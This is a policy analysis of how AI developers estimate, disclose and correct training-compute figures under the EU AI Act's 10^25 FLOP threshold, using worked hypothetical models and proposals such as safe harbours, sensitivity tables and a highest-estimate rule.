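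According to the Commission's guidelines, European providers should estimate their training compute before the main training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, they notify the Commission. If not, they monitor their actual and expected compute use during training and for the rest of the model's life.

The developer of Model X would not notify anyone based on its forecast of 0.98 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose that after a week of training the counters show a steady utilization of 45%. The developer can now foresee a total of 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, so the two-week notification period begins and it has to notify the Commission by the 21st day. The run passes 10^25 FLOP only on the 26th day.

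Replacing a forecast with a final figure should not count as a restatement, because a developer that had to publish a formal correction every time would learn to forecast vaguely. A short explanation, such as "utilisation was 45%, not 38%", is enough. The regulator should still keep the forecasts. A single error of nearly a fifth is unremarkable, but a developer whose forecasts are always just under the threshold and whose final figures are always above it is probably not using its best judgement.

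### When a released model crosses the threshold

A restatement has more serious consequences if the model is already on the market. Under the Commission's reading of the Act, a provider's duties begin when its model meets the condition for systemic risk. For Model X, they therefore began on the 26th day of training, whatever figure its developer reported. Restating the figure reveals that the developer has been neglecting duties it already had.

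The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Act allows such fines only for intentional or negligent infringements, which protects a developer that made a careful estimate. But the developer of Model X had the hardware logs all along, and a regulator could well consider it negligent for not using them.

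This gives developers a reason not to improve their measurements. A developer that suspects its logs would show more than 10^25 FLOP gains nothing by checking them, because a high result would require it to notify the Commission and admit that it is late. If it never does the calculation, it can keep describing 6PD as its best judgement. The risk is greatest for models just below the threshold, where better measurements would be most useful to the regulator.

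Exempting released models from the consequences of a restatement would remove this deterrent but create a worse problem. A developer could release Model X at 0.90, correct the figure a month later and never take on the duties. A better rule would apply the duties from the date of the restatement and deal with the earlier period separately.

Most of the duties can start late, because the developer can still evaluate the model, secure its parameters, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. But it cannot redo its decision about whether to release the model, or take back parameters it has published. The European rules already make allowances for models from before 2 August 2025, whose providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not expect those providers to retrain a model if this is impossible for actions performed in the past, or if retrieving information about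 the training data would be disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify such cases. Developers who restate a model's compute could have a similar arrangement with a much shorter deadline, perhaps three months.

A developer whose model is near the threshold can also contest the classification. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP when it judges whether the model is among the most advanced, so the developer of Model X, at 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, would have a better case than most. The developer's duties would continue while the Commission decided.

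Downward revisions call for more caution. If the developer of Model Y reported 1.15 and hardware logs now show 0.92, it should keep meeting its duties until the regulator accepts the new figure. Otherwise, a developer could end its duties by filing a lower number. Model Y's developer will meanwhile carry some duties the law was not meant to impose on it, but the delay should be short if the reconciliation is clear.

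### A safe harbour for corrections

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from a penalty if they meet set conditions. For compute, it could protect a developer from fines for the period before a restatement if:

- the developer followed its method statement and had not already calculated the higher figure;
- it reported the revision within two weeks of finding it, before the regulator asked about the model;
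- it filed a full reconciliation and took on the duties from that date.

American tax law similarly spares taxpayers who apply in time to correct their methods. The timing condition matters more now that European enforcement has begun. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent providers its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. A developer that corrects its figure only after receiving such a request has not really done so voluntarily.

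It is less clear whether the safe harbour should cover errors. The accounting test is whether the information was available, and the developer of Model X fails it because the logs existed. But a safe harbour that excluded every developer with unused logs would protect almost nobody, since large developers keep such records. A test of whether the developer had actually done the calculation would be more generous, and would give developers that had not done it a reason to do so. The regulator could still impose a reduced fine for carelessness.

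Developers could abuse the protection by reporting a low figure, waiting to see whether anyone asks, and correcting it when the model is no longer important to them. A model may be commercially valuable for only about a year, so even a six-month delay would avoid much of the burden. The safe harbour should therefore expire soon after release, for example after three months, and a developer should be able to use it only once for the same kind of omission. These limits would again discourage some corrections to figures for older models, but that seems acceptable because a developer that wants protection would have to check its logs early.

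### Methods that go out of date

A method can become inaccurate without anyone changing it. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on the stages after pretraining. They say they would probably not have anticipated such a shift a year earlier. A method statement that covered only pretraining would have captured nearly all of an older model's compute but missed about a fifth of R1's.

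Longer texts have a similar effect because 6PD leaves out most of the compute for attention. Erben and colleagues compare two estimates for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a simple one of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25. The gap is only about 6% because roughly 5% of the training used very long texts. They advise using a more detailed formula if developers start to train mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

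Continuous training is a problem for any method that assumes a training run has a beginning and an end. If the developer of Model Z updates it every month and each update takes 0.02 × 10^25 FLOP, the total passes the threshold in the second month, even though no single update looks important. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer should notify the authorities when it commits to a training plan that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. Model Z's developer would therefore notify them before the first update.

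The method statement should list in advance what will trigger a review. Two useful triggers are a new kind of work in the training process and a growing gap between the declared method's estimate and a rough check by another method. Model X's 30% gap would have prompted a review before release. A developer that waits until the formula is plainly wrong will have to restate several old figures instead of one.

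### Changes that a regulator orders

A developer needs to justify a change of method it chooses to make, but if a regulator changes the rules, the developer only needs to apply the new method correctly. IAS 8 makes the same distinction between voluntary changes and changes required by a new standard. If a company bases its accounting policy on another standard-setter's guidance and changes the policy when that guidance changes, the change still counts as voluntary under IAS 8. Similarly, a developer that changes its method to follow a new edition of the Frontier Model Forum's guidance should have to justify the change.

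A required change of method can move a model across the threshold without any action by the developer. The European Commission currently lets providers leave out calculations that they repeat to save memory, but warns that its list of exclusions may change. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2P per token, raising the total from 6PD to 8PD. If Model Z was trained this way and the Commission began counting the repeated work, the model's architecture-based estimate would rise from 0.95 to 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP.

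A change of method could also end the duties that apply to a model. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data but include the compute used to generate sample answers that depend on the model's current state. Under their definition, Model X's figure would drop from 1.17 to 0.99.

Applying new definitions only to models whose main training run starts after a set date would avoid both results. The developer of Model Z planned its run under the old rules and could not have known they would change. Figures for old and new models would then use different definitions, so developers should also recalculate the old figures for comparison, but the recalculated figures should not affect the models' legal status. A developer that changes its method voluntarily deserves less protection, because it chose when to make the change.

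Under IAS 8, a company must disclose that a new accounting standard is coming and what it knows about the likely impact. If every AI developer similarly reported how a proposed rule would change its compute figures, the regulator could count beforehand how many models would cross the threshold and, if necessary, adjust the threshold when it changes the rule.

People disagree about how often the rules should change. Casper and colleagues call for quarterly or half-yearly updates to both thresholds and accounting standards, because nobody knows how trends in training and computational efficiency will affect the compute used for leading models. The Commission has set no timetable and plans to review its guidelines when necessary. This avoids needless changes, but an outdated rule can remain in place until somebody decides to act.

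Quarterly changes would be a problem for training runs that last up to six months, since a developer could start under one definition and finish two revisions later. Erben and colleagues, who recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year, want regulators to publish guidance on future changes early enough for developers to plan. The two proposals are compatible if the regulator reviews the method every quarter but puts changes into force once a year, with an emergency procedure for a serious loophole. Each reported figure should then be labeled with the edition of the rules used to calculate it, so that a reader comparing a 2027 model with a 2029 model can tell whether the definition changed in between.

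## Disclosing every input to the estimate

A method statement contains no values, so it does not show whether a developer used a low utilisation figure in its declared formula. A disclosure rule would require the developer to give every number it used, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation. The European Commission (2025) already expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, but its guidelines do not list the inputs or require providers to publish them.

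### What a reader needs

The developer should give the inputs separately for each phase, because pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and data generation use different numbers of chips and lengths of text.

| Input | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Total, active per token, and frozen |
| Tokens | Size of the dataset and number of passes over it; tokens generated, including discarded ones |
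| Text length | Share of tokens in texts of each length, with the model's layers and width |
| Chips | Type and number, with a separate line for each type |
| Time | Hours, and whether they include faults and restarts |
| Peak speed | The figure used, and the number format it applies to |
| Utilisation | The value, whether measured or assumed, on which run and with which tool |
| Omissions | Each kind of work left out, the reason, and its approximate size |

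The first three rows allow an architecture-based estimate and the next four a hardware-based one.

The number format is on the list because a chip's peak speed depends on it. Suppose Model X's chips can do twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. Work that came to 45% of the 16-bit peak is then 22.5% of the 8-bit peak. A developer who uses 22.5% with the 16-bit peak gets 0.58 × 10^25 FLOP, half the correct figure of 1.17 × 10^25. Each input is correct on its own, so a reader can find the mistake only if the developer has said which number format each one refers to.

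Utilisation needs the longest explanation because a bare "45%" could be a reading from the chips' counters, the share of time the chips were busy, a figure from an earlier run, or a value calculated backwards from 6PD, which could not then be used to check 6PD. Even a measurement can be wrong. *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 article, warns that software tools for counting operations sometimes overcount or undercount. It also says that hardware and training time alone do not replace a FLOP figure.

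Outsiders have to guess when inputs are missing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of models, explains how it guesses in *Estimation*. If a developer gives the chips, the training time, the number format and the utilisation, the calculation needs no assumptions. If only the utilisation is missing, Epoch AI estimates it from comparable models, typically at 30–50%. A missing number format can matter more, and for MedBERT, a small medical model trained on one chip for a week, it could change the result by a factor of four.

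Epoch AI gives each entry a 90% confidence interval. For its best-documented models, the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate. The factor is 10 where more is ambiguous, and 31 where the training time and hardware are guesses. Even a factor of 3 would put Model Z, at 0.97 × 10^25, between 0.3 and 2.9 × 10^25. Such outside estimates are useful for studying trends but cannot show whether a model near a threshold is above it.

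### One disclosure in full

*Thomson*, the 2026 report on a family of language models, comes close to what a disclosure rule would require. Its compute section lists the inputs for each of the five stages of training the larger model, which ran on Nvidia B200 chips with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s in a 16-bit format. In the table, "preference training" means training on pairs of better and worse answers, and "judging" means running other models to score the answers.

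| Stage | Chips | Seconds | Utilisation | × 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 128 | 1,021,968 | 85% | 250 |
| Preference training 1 | 64 | 22,320 | 66% | 2.13 |
| Preference training 2 | 64 | 34,020 | 66% | 3.25 |
| Reinforcement learning 1, training | 208 | 230,400 | 35% | 37.6 |
| Reinforcement learning 1, judging | 32 | 230,400 | 35% | 5.80 |
| Reinforcement learning 2, training | 224 | 494,208 | 56% | 140 |
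| Reinforcement learning 2, judging | 32 | 494,208 | 56% | 20.0 |
| Total | | | | 460 |

A reader can reproduce every line of the calculation. The stages add up to 21 days, which matches the three weeks of training that the report mentions elsewhere. The compute estimate is about 2.2 times what a uniform 30% utilisation would give, mainly because of continued pretraining and the second round of reinforcement learning.

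The separate lines also prevent an averaging mistake. The simple average of the seven utilisation figures is 57%, which would give a total of about 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP. This total is too low because the average weights a stage of a few hours the same as one of 12 days.

Because the inputs are public, a reader can also question them. A utilisation of 85% is far above the 20–60% that Erben and colleagues consider typical for large models. The training software may have been exceptionally efficient, or the figure may be the share of time the chips were busy, which is usually higher than the share of peak speed they achieve. If the true value were 50%, the total would fall to about 3.6 × 10^23. The token count could help to check the utilisation. The model uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, so under the 6PD formula, the figure for continued pretraining corresponds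 to roughly 2.5 trillion tokens. *Thomson* names this architecture-based method as a cross-check but gives the formula without a result.

The report gives an uncertainty range for each utilisation figure. The ranges vary in width from about 1 percentage point for continued pretraining to 19 for the second round of reinforcement learning. The total would be 3.8 × 10^23 if every stage were at the low end of its range and 5.4 × 10^23 if every stage were at the high end.

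The disclosure's main weakness is that its table omits some of the compute. Thomson's developers started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the table excludes the compute used to train it, which the European guidelines count. The table also excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data, although the developers used such data in preference training. Including both would probably not change the legal result, because a model with 17 billion active parameters would need more than 90 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. For a larger model, omissions like these could change that result, and a reader who checked only the arithmetic would not notice them.

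### Why text length matters

An architecture-based estimate sometimes needs more inputs than the parameter and token counts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a dense model with 405 billion parameters that accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens and that Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The parameter and training token counts are enough for the 6PD estimate, but to reproduce the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a reader also has to know the lengths of the training texts and add the compute for attention.

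During training, attention takes about 6 × l × w × n operations per token for a model with l layers of width w and texts of n tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with a width of 16,384. The detailed rows below also leave out the table that turns tokens into numbers, because the model looks up its entries instead of multiplying by them.

| Assumption | FLOP per token, × 10^12 | Total, × 10^25 FLOP |
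|---|---|---|
| 6PD | 2.43 | 3.79 |
| Detailed, all texts 8,192 tokens long | 2.52 | 3.94 |
| Detailed, 5% of tokens in texts of 131,072 | 2.60 | 4.06 |
| Detailed, all texts 131,072 tokens long | 4.05 | 6.31 |

The third row is closest to how Meta trained the model. All four totals are far above the European threshold, so the choice among them does not change Llama 3.1's status. But a model with a similar design and a 6PD estimate of 0.95 × 10^25 would be above the threshold once its developer added attention, and nobody could tell that from P and D alone.

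The term "detailed count" is not precise enough, because detailed counts can differ in which pairs of tokens they include. A language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so it uses about half of all possible pairs. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on software for training models, counts only that half. NVIDIA's published formula for measuring the speed of its chips counts every pair, and gives about 4.1 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 even if all the texts are short.

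*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) reports detailed compute counts for three Llama 2 models that are 12%, 13% and 20% above 6PD. The 20% is for the largest model, in which groups of attention heads share some parameters and so need less compute. Much of that gap seems to come from the formula ignoring this sharing. A longer formula can therefore be less accurate than 6PD, so developers should disclose the formula along with the numbers.

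### Testing the inputs with a sensitivity table

A sensitivity table shows how the result changes when an input changes. Accounting rules already call for something similar when a small change in an assumption could materially alter a company's accounts.

Model Y shows why this would help. Its hardware-based estimate of 0.92 × 10^25 FLOP is correctly lower than its 6PD estimate of 1.15 × 10^25, because some parameters were frozen. Suppose another developer trains a model with the same number of parameters and tokens but freezes nothing, so that training does use 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. The run takes 10,000 chips 800 hours, or about 33 days, at a measured utilisation of 40%. The developer assumes 32% instead of using the measured figure, and so reports 0.92 × 10^25.

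Both developers can now publish the same pair of totals, 1.15 and 0.92, and say that they prefer the hardware-based method. The table shows what each would report at different levels of utilisation, in units of 10^25 FLOP, with the published figures in bold.

| Utilisation | Model Y, 26 days | Unfrozen version, 33 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 32% | 0.72 | **0.92** |
| 35% | 0.79 | 1.01 |
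| 40% | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| 41% | **0.92** | 1.18 |
| 45% | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 1.12 | 1.44 |

The unfrozen version crosses the threshold at a utilisation of 34.7%. About three-quarters of Epoch AI's typical range of 30–50% is above that point, so the reported figure depends on an unusually low assumption of 32%. Model Y crosses at 44.5%, which is also inside the typical range, but its developer measured 41%, which keeps it below the threshold. The label "measured" or "assumed" is therefore as important as the table. A regulator who sees "assumed" next to 32% can ask for the measured utilisation, which is 40% and puts the unfrozen version above the threshold at 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP.

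Without these details, the low report might pass, because the true figure is 25% above the reported one, which is within the Commission's 30% margin. Disclosing the assumption makes it harder for the developer to claim that 32% was its best judgement, but as in accounting, disclosure does not make a bad assumption acceptable.

Because the hardware formula multiplies its inputs, raising any one of them by 8.5% would take the unfrozen version from 0.92 to 1.00. The developer knows how many chips it used, can read the hours from a log and can get the peak speed from the manufacturer, so only utilisation is likely to be that far off. But if the hours and the utilisation are both 5% too low, the true figure is about 10% higher than the reported one, and a table that varied one input at a time would miss this. The developer should therefore add a row that sets every uncertain input to the high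 end of its reasonable range.

A sensitivity table should include the value at which the model crosses the threshold. Otherwise, the developer of the unfrozen version could show only 28%, 30% and 32%, which all give results below 10^25 FLOP. A model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP does not need a table, since no reasonable assumption would bring it under the threshold.

### Itemised reports

Casper and colleagues want developers to explain each estimate and justify each exemption in an itemised report that an auditor can check. The report would be modelled on the records companies send to financial regulators. Casper and colleagues expect regulators to spot problems in these reports, and developers to take more care because they have to write them.

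The report matters more in their scheme than it would under the European guidelines, because it has to support several exemptions. A developer could leave out compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, but would have to show that this work did not also make the model more capable. If it documented the estimate, it could also estimate the compute behind queries it bought from another company, for example from what it paid and the market price of compute.

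Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, to show how narrow counting can mislead. Its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of developing R1, another DeepSeek model whose outputs were used to train V3, and the company had not published R1's cost separately. The figure may have been accurate for the work it covered, but readers could easily mistake it for the cost of the whole project.

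The documentation list by Erben and colleagues is shorter and more technical. Developers would keep the following and give it to a regulator on request:

- the computing capacity assigned to each phase of training;
- utilisation, measured and based on scaling experiments;
- the estimation method and its assumptions;
- the duration of training;
- the architecture, including how many parameters are active.

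The list covers the hardware-based method well, but it omits the number of training tokens, which is needed to calculate 6PD, unless the developer includes it under its method. The main strength of the proposal by Casper and colleagues is that developers would also report what they left out, which the list does not require. A good rule would combine the two and require developers to give the size of each exemption as well as the reason for it. Suppose the developer of Model X leaves out its synthetic data because it has published them. If it reports "synthetic data, publicly accessible, 0.18 × 10^25 FLOP" instead of just "synthetic data, publicly accessible", the regulator can see that the exemption lowers the estimate from 1.17 × 10^25 to 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP.

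The extra work should be modest. A technical team of at most three dozen people developed the Thomson models and published inputs for every stage. Developers near a threshold are much larger and already need most of these numbers to plan their training runs.

### What developers disclose now

Few developers publish anything this detailed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure criteria for their main models, including nine criteria about compute. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to other businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. Excluding the criterion about who provided the computing power, established technology companies met an average of 18.8% of the compute criteria, and start-ups met 21.4%.

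Disclosure has also declined. The average score over all topics in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although Wan and colleagues had changed the questions and made some of them harder. The new questions do not explain every loss. AI21 Labs, for example, reported 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but no figure in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% over the same period. Meta had published the parameter and token counts of Llama 3.1 but released no technical report for its successor, Llama 4, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out.

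Outsiders often lack the inputs for either method. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, including its size. The hardware details are usually missing too. The Epoch AI dataset *Compute-intensive models* lists xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at 4.64 × 10^26 FLOP, based on the training time of a 100,000-chip cluster. Even the Commission had to assume 50% utilisation in both of its hardware-based examples, because the calculations started from chip-hours alone.

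The index predates the start of European enforcement in August 2026, so disclosure may have improved since. But the European rules mainly require disclosure to authorities. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, only encourages them to consider publishing what they document.

### Secrecy and checking

Developers have good reason to keep some inputs secret. Parameter counts and token counts show competitors how a company divides its compute between a larger model and more data, and utilisation shows how good its engineers are. Publishing the total with one input can also reveal another. If the developer of Model Z publishes a total of 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP and 100 billion parameters, anyone can divide the total by six times the parameter count and get 15.8 trillion tokens. The total alone reveals less, because a model with half the parameters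 and twice the tokens would have the same total.

This argument is weaker for open models, whose parameters anyone can count. Yet Wan and colleagues found that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, three of the best-known open-model developers, all scored in the bottom half of their index. Trade secrets probably explain only part of this, and another reason may be that few customers ask for the information.

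**Publication** allows the most checking. Researchers could compare developers and notice odd inputs, such as the 85% in *Thomson*. Publication would also help companies that build products on someone else's model. The AI Act lets them complain to the AI Office if they think the model's provider has broken the rules, but they must give reasons, and they could hardly argue that a compute figure is too low without seeing the inputs. The disadvantage is that careful developers would reveal the most, while a developer willing to publish false numbers would lose nothing.

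**Confidential filing** lets a regulator repeat the calculation without revealing trade secrets to the public. The Commission must protect trade secrets in information it obtains as a supervisor, so a developer has little reason to refuse it exact numbers, apart from the risk of a leak. But only the regulator's staff can then find mistakes. If they are too busy or lack the expertise, the filing becomes a formality without the public knowing.

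Disclosing ranges works for some models. Suppose developers publish exact chip-hours and peak speed, but give utilisation in bands of ten percentage points. For Model X, a band of 40–50% gives 1.04 to 1.30 × 10^25 FLOP, so readers know that the model is above the threshold. For Model Z, the same band gives 0.86 to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which falls on both sides of the threshold. Giving ranges for several inputs makes the estimate less certain still, because the errors compound. If the chips, hours and utilisation could each be 10% higher or lower than stated, Model Z could be anywhere from 0.71 to 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator would also have to fix the bands, since a developer free to choose its own could report a utilisation of 40% in a band that ends at 40% instead of one that starts there.

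Developers should probably file every input with the regulator and publish a summary. The summary would give the total, the method, the list of omissions and whether utilisation was measured, none of which reveals the model's design. A developer whose total is close to a threshold should also publish its chip-hours and its chips' peak speed, so that readers can calculate the utilisation behind the total and judge whether it is plausible. This would reveal something about the developer's efficiency, but outside checking is most useful when the total is close to a threshold.

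### What disclosure cannot reveal

A developer can disclose every input and still report false values. The developer of the unfrozen version could claim that it froze 60% of the parameters, as Model Y's developer did, and report 26 days at 41% instead of 33 days at 40%. Both methods would then give 0.92 × 10^25 FLOP, and the disclosure would be identical to Model Y's honest one. Recalculating from the disclosed inputs would not reveal the false claims, so a reviewer would need records that the developer does not control, such as a cloud provider's bills.

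Omitted work is harder to find, because every disclosed number can be true. If Model X's developer had generated its data and sample answers on a separate cluster and disclosed only the main one, the architecture-based and hardware-based estimates would agree at 0.90 × 10^25 FLOP, even though 0.27 × 10^25 FLOP was missing. Requiring developers to list what they omitted helps, because a developer that leaves something off the list has made a false statement and can't claim it was never asked for the information. But a reader can't tell from the list alone whether it is complete.

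A disclosure rule has no effect on a training run that the developer never reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the regimes it examines has an independent technical way to verify that developers have disclosed all relevant runs, or that they have not avoided a threshold by dividing training between places that report separately. A developer that splits a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP between two companies could file two accurate tables of 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP each, and a regulator could add them up only if it knew that both were for the same model.

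## Reporting the highest of several estimates

Even if the developer of Model X discloses every input, the regulator still has two totals, 0.90 and 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, and no rule about which one counts. A highest-estimate rule decides this in advance. The regulator fixes a list of methods, the developer applies all of them, and the largest result becomes the model's reported training compute:

C = max(C₁, C₂, …, Cₘ)

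Here C₁ to Cₘ are the results of the m methods on the list. If the list contains two methods, 6PD and the hardware formula, the developer reports 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP for Model X, 1.15 × 10^25 for Model Y and 0.97 × 10^25 for Model Z. Only X and Y cross the European threshold.

Requiring the developer to declare a single method caught at most one of the three models, and the developer could choose which. The highest-estimate rule removes that choice, so the developer can avoid the duties only by bringing every estimate on the list below the threshold. The disadvantage is that Model Y now counts as above the threshold, although it actually used 0.92 × 10^25 FLOP.

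### Averages and ranges

A regulator who wants two estimates does not have to use the higher one. The table compares five ways of combining them. Results are in units of 10^25 FLOP, and those above the threshold are in bold. The last column is for a model whose two estimates are further apart.

| Reported figure | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Estimates of 0.70 and 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
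| Harmonic mean | **1.02** | **1.02** | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Geometric mean | **1.03** | **1.03** | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Arithmetic mean | **1.04** | **1.04** | 0.96 | **1.05** |
| Highest | **1.17** | **1.15** | 0.97 | **1.40** |

Erben and colleagues recommend the harmonic mean in their study's annex but the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two estimates) in the main text. The choice could determine whether the result exceeds a threshold of 1. For example, estimates of 0.75 and 1.40 have a geometric mean of 1.02 and a harmonic mean of 0.98.

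The main text explains that it uses the geometric mean because it treats a ratio between two estimates the same way whichever method gives the higher one. The annex gives no reason for preferring the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower estimate. The harmonic mean is always less than twice the lower estimate, so a developer with one estimate of 0.50 × 10^25 or less would stay below the threshold however high the other was.

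Averages are also easier to manipulate. The developer of Model X could bring the model's harmonic mean below the threshold by lowering the 6PD estimate from 0.90 to 0.87, a 3% change it could probably achieve by rounding. Under the highest-estimate rule, lowering the 6PD estimate would have no effect, and the developer would have to lower the hardware-based estimate by almost 15%.

Reporting a range, such as 0.90–1.17, is the most informative option because it shows how far the methods disagree. But a law with a threshold must still specify which end of the range counts. Applying the duties whenever the top of the range is above 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to using the highest estimate, and applying them only when the whole range is above it is equivalent to using the lowest. A sensible rule would have developers report every estimate and use the highest only for comparison with the threshold.

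### How far the methods disagree

How much the choice of rule matters depends on how much the methods' estimates usually differ, and the evidence on this is limited. In a comparison of 23 models that Erben and colleagues take from Epoch AI, the larger estimate was on average 1.4 times the smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Erben and colleagues do not say which method usually gave the larger estimate.

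Erben and colleagues expect hardware-based estimates to include all computation and therefore to be an upper bound. If these estimates are nearly always higher, a rule to report the highest estimate has almost the same effect as requiring the hardware-based method, and the second calculation adds work but changes few results. Models like Y would be the exceptions.

Erben and colleagues also say that the methods differ by at most a factor of two. They cite Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, which makes a weaker claim. It compared the two estimates for "a few models", found that they differed by no more than a factor of 1.7, and says in a note that the methods "tend to be" within a factor of two.

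The figures from the 23 models suggest that some pairs of estimates differ by more than a factor of two. If the average ratio is 1.4 and no ratio exceeds 2, the standard deviation is largest when 60% of the ratios are exactly 1 and 40% are exactly 2. It is then 0.49, well below the 0.68 for these models. A factor of two is therefore a fair description of a typical upper range but not a maximum.

The study also reports an R² of 0.897, meaning that one estimate accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other. This mostly shows that both methods can be used to distinguish small models from large ones. If the regression used logarithms and the models' compute typically varied by a factor of ten around the average, the unexplained 10% would leave a typical scatter of about a factor of two. A developer near a threshold needs to know the size of that scatter rather than the R².

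Very large gaps usually mean that the two figures describe different work. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, a 2025 paper, calculated the utilisation implied by the reported FLOP and chip-hours of 119 models. It divided the chip-hours the FLOP would take at peak speed by the chip-hours the developers had reported. For 19 models (16%), the result was either below 10% or above 100%, and a result above 100% would mean that the chips had run faster than their peak. Many of these were fine-tuned models whose FLOP figure included the original training while the chip-hours covered only the fine-tuning. In other cases, Epoch AI's database and the chip manufacturer gave different peak speeds.

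Reporting the highest estimate would work well for the fine-tuned models, since the larger figure includes all the training, but badly when the peak speed is wrong. If one of two estimates is right, an error that makes the other too low has no effect, but an error that makes it too high raises the reported figure.

Specialists disagree about which method is more accurate. Epoch AI prefers counting operations from the architecture, because hardware-based estimates usually require a guess about utilisation. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based estimates for regulation. The two positions are compatible, because Epoch AI mostly works from published papers, while a developer can measure its own utilisation.

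### When two methods are really one

A highest-estimate rule protects against an error only if the methods do not share it. The usual measure of utilisation, called model FLOP utilisation, fails this test because engineers calculate it from 6PD. In the hardware formula, the number of chips, the time and the peak speed then cancel:

N × L × H × (6PD / (N × L × H)) = 6PD

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, a 2026 paper on predicting electricity use, points out that model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is calculated only from the architecture and the measured training speed, unlike hardware counter readings.

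Model X's developer could therefore escape the rule by following ordinary engineering practice. Its chips could have performed 2.59 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, so dividing the 6PD estimate of 0.90 by 2.59 gives a utilisation of 34.7%. If the developer reports that figure instead of the 45% from the counters, both estimates come to 0.90, and the highest is therefore 0.90. The same calculation would hurt Model Y's developer, because it would raise the hardware-based estimate from 0.92 to 1.15 and remove the evidence that some parameters were frozen.

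The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows what developers typically publish. It counts six operations per active parameter per token, leaves out repeated calculations and attention (about 2% of the total in pretraining), and divides by the chips' peak speed in a 16-bit format. This gives a utilisation of 21% when pretraining ran steadily and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. Applying the 21% to the whole run would make the hardware-based estimate about 17% higher than the one based on the 18% average. The difference would come only from mixing two time periods, though it would look like a disagreement between two methods.

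A longer formula can mislead in a similar way. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) calculates utilisation with an extra term for attention, so each token needs 6P + 12lwn operations, where l is the number of layers, w their width and n the length of the text. For a width of 12,000 and texts of 8,000 tokens, the extra term adds 11%. A developer who used this utilisation in the hardware formula would get a figure 11% above 6PD and might attribute the difference to extra work measured on the hardware, when it came only from using a more detailed architecture-based estimate.

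Erben and colleagues run into this problem. They define utilisation in their hardware formula as model FLOP utilisation, which they calculate from tokens per second. If developers followed that definition exactly, both estimates in the study's proposal would equal 6PD, and so would any average of them. This may also explain some of the agreement among the 23 models, if their developers reported utilisation in the usual way.

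#### Measurements that would be independent

Counters on the chips record operations as they happen, without using P or D. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a set of tests for AI computing systems, uses both approaches. For one type of chip, its software calculates utilisation from a description of the model. For Google's chips, it adds up the operations recorded in a log of the run and divides by the time the chips were active. The second approach is closer to an independent measurement, but a developer must multiply the result by the chips' active time, not by the length of the whole run.

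Counters also record work that the law may exclude. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) separates model FLOP, which the architecture requires, from hardware FLOP, which include everything the chips perform, including calculations repeated to save memory. The choice of measure made little difference for a trillion-parameter model with a method that repeats only a few steps. Utilisation was 56.3% based on model FLOP and 57.0% based on hardware FLOP.

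If Model Z's developer repeated the whole forward pass, the counters would show 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 0.97 × 10^25. The highest-estimate rule would then put the model above the threshold because of work that the European guidelines let developers leave out. The developer can subtract the repeated work, but it has to calculate the deduction from the architecture, which makes the hardware-based estimate less independent.

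If a developer uses the same peak speed to calculate utilisation and to convert utilisation back into compute, the peak cancels, even if it is wrong. The number format causes an error only when the developer mixes formats. For example, Model X's 45% utilisation refers to the 16-bit peak. Multiplying it by an 8-bit peak twice as high would double the estimate to 2.34 × 10^25 FLOP, and a developer following the highest-estimate rule would then report the wrong figure.

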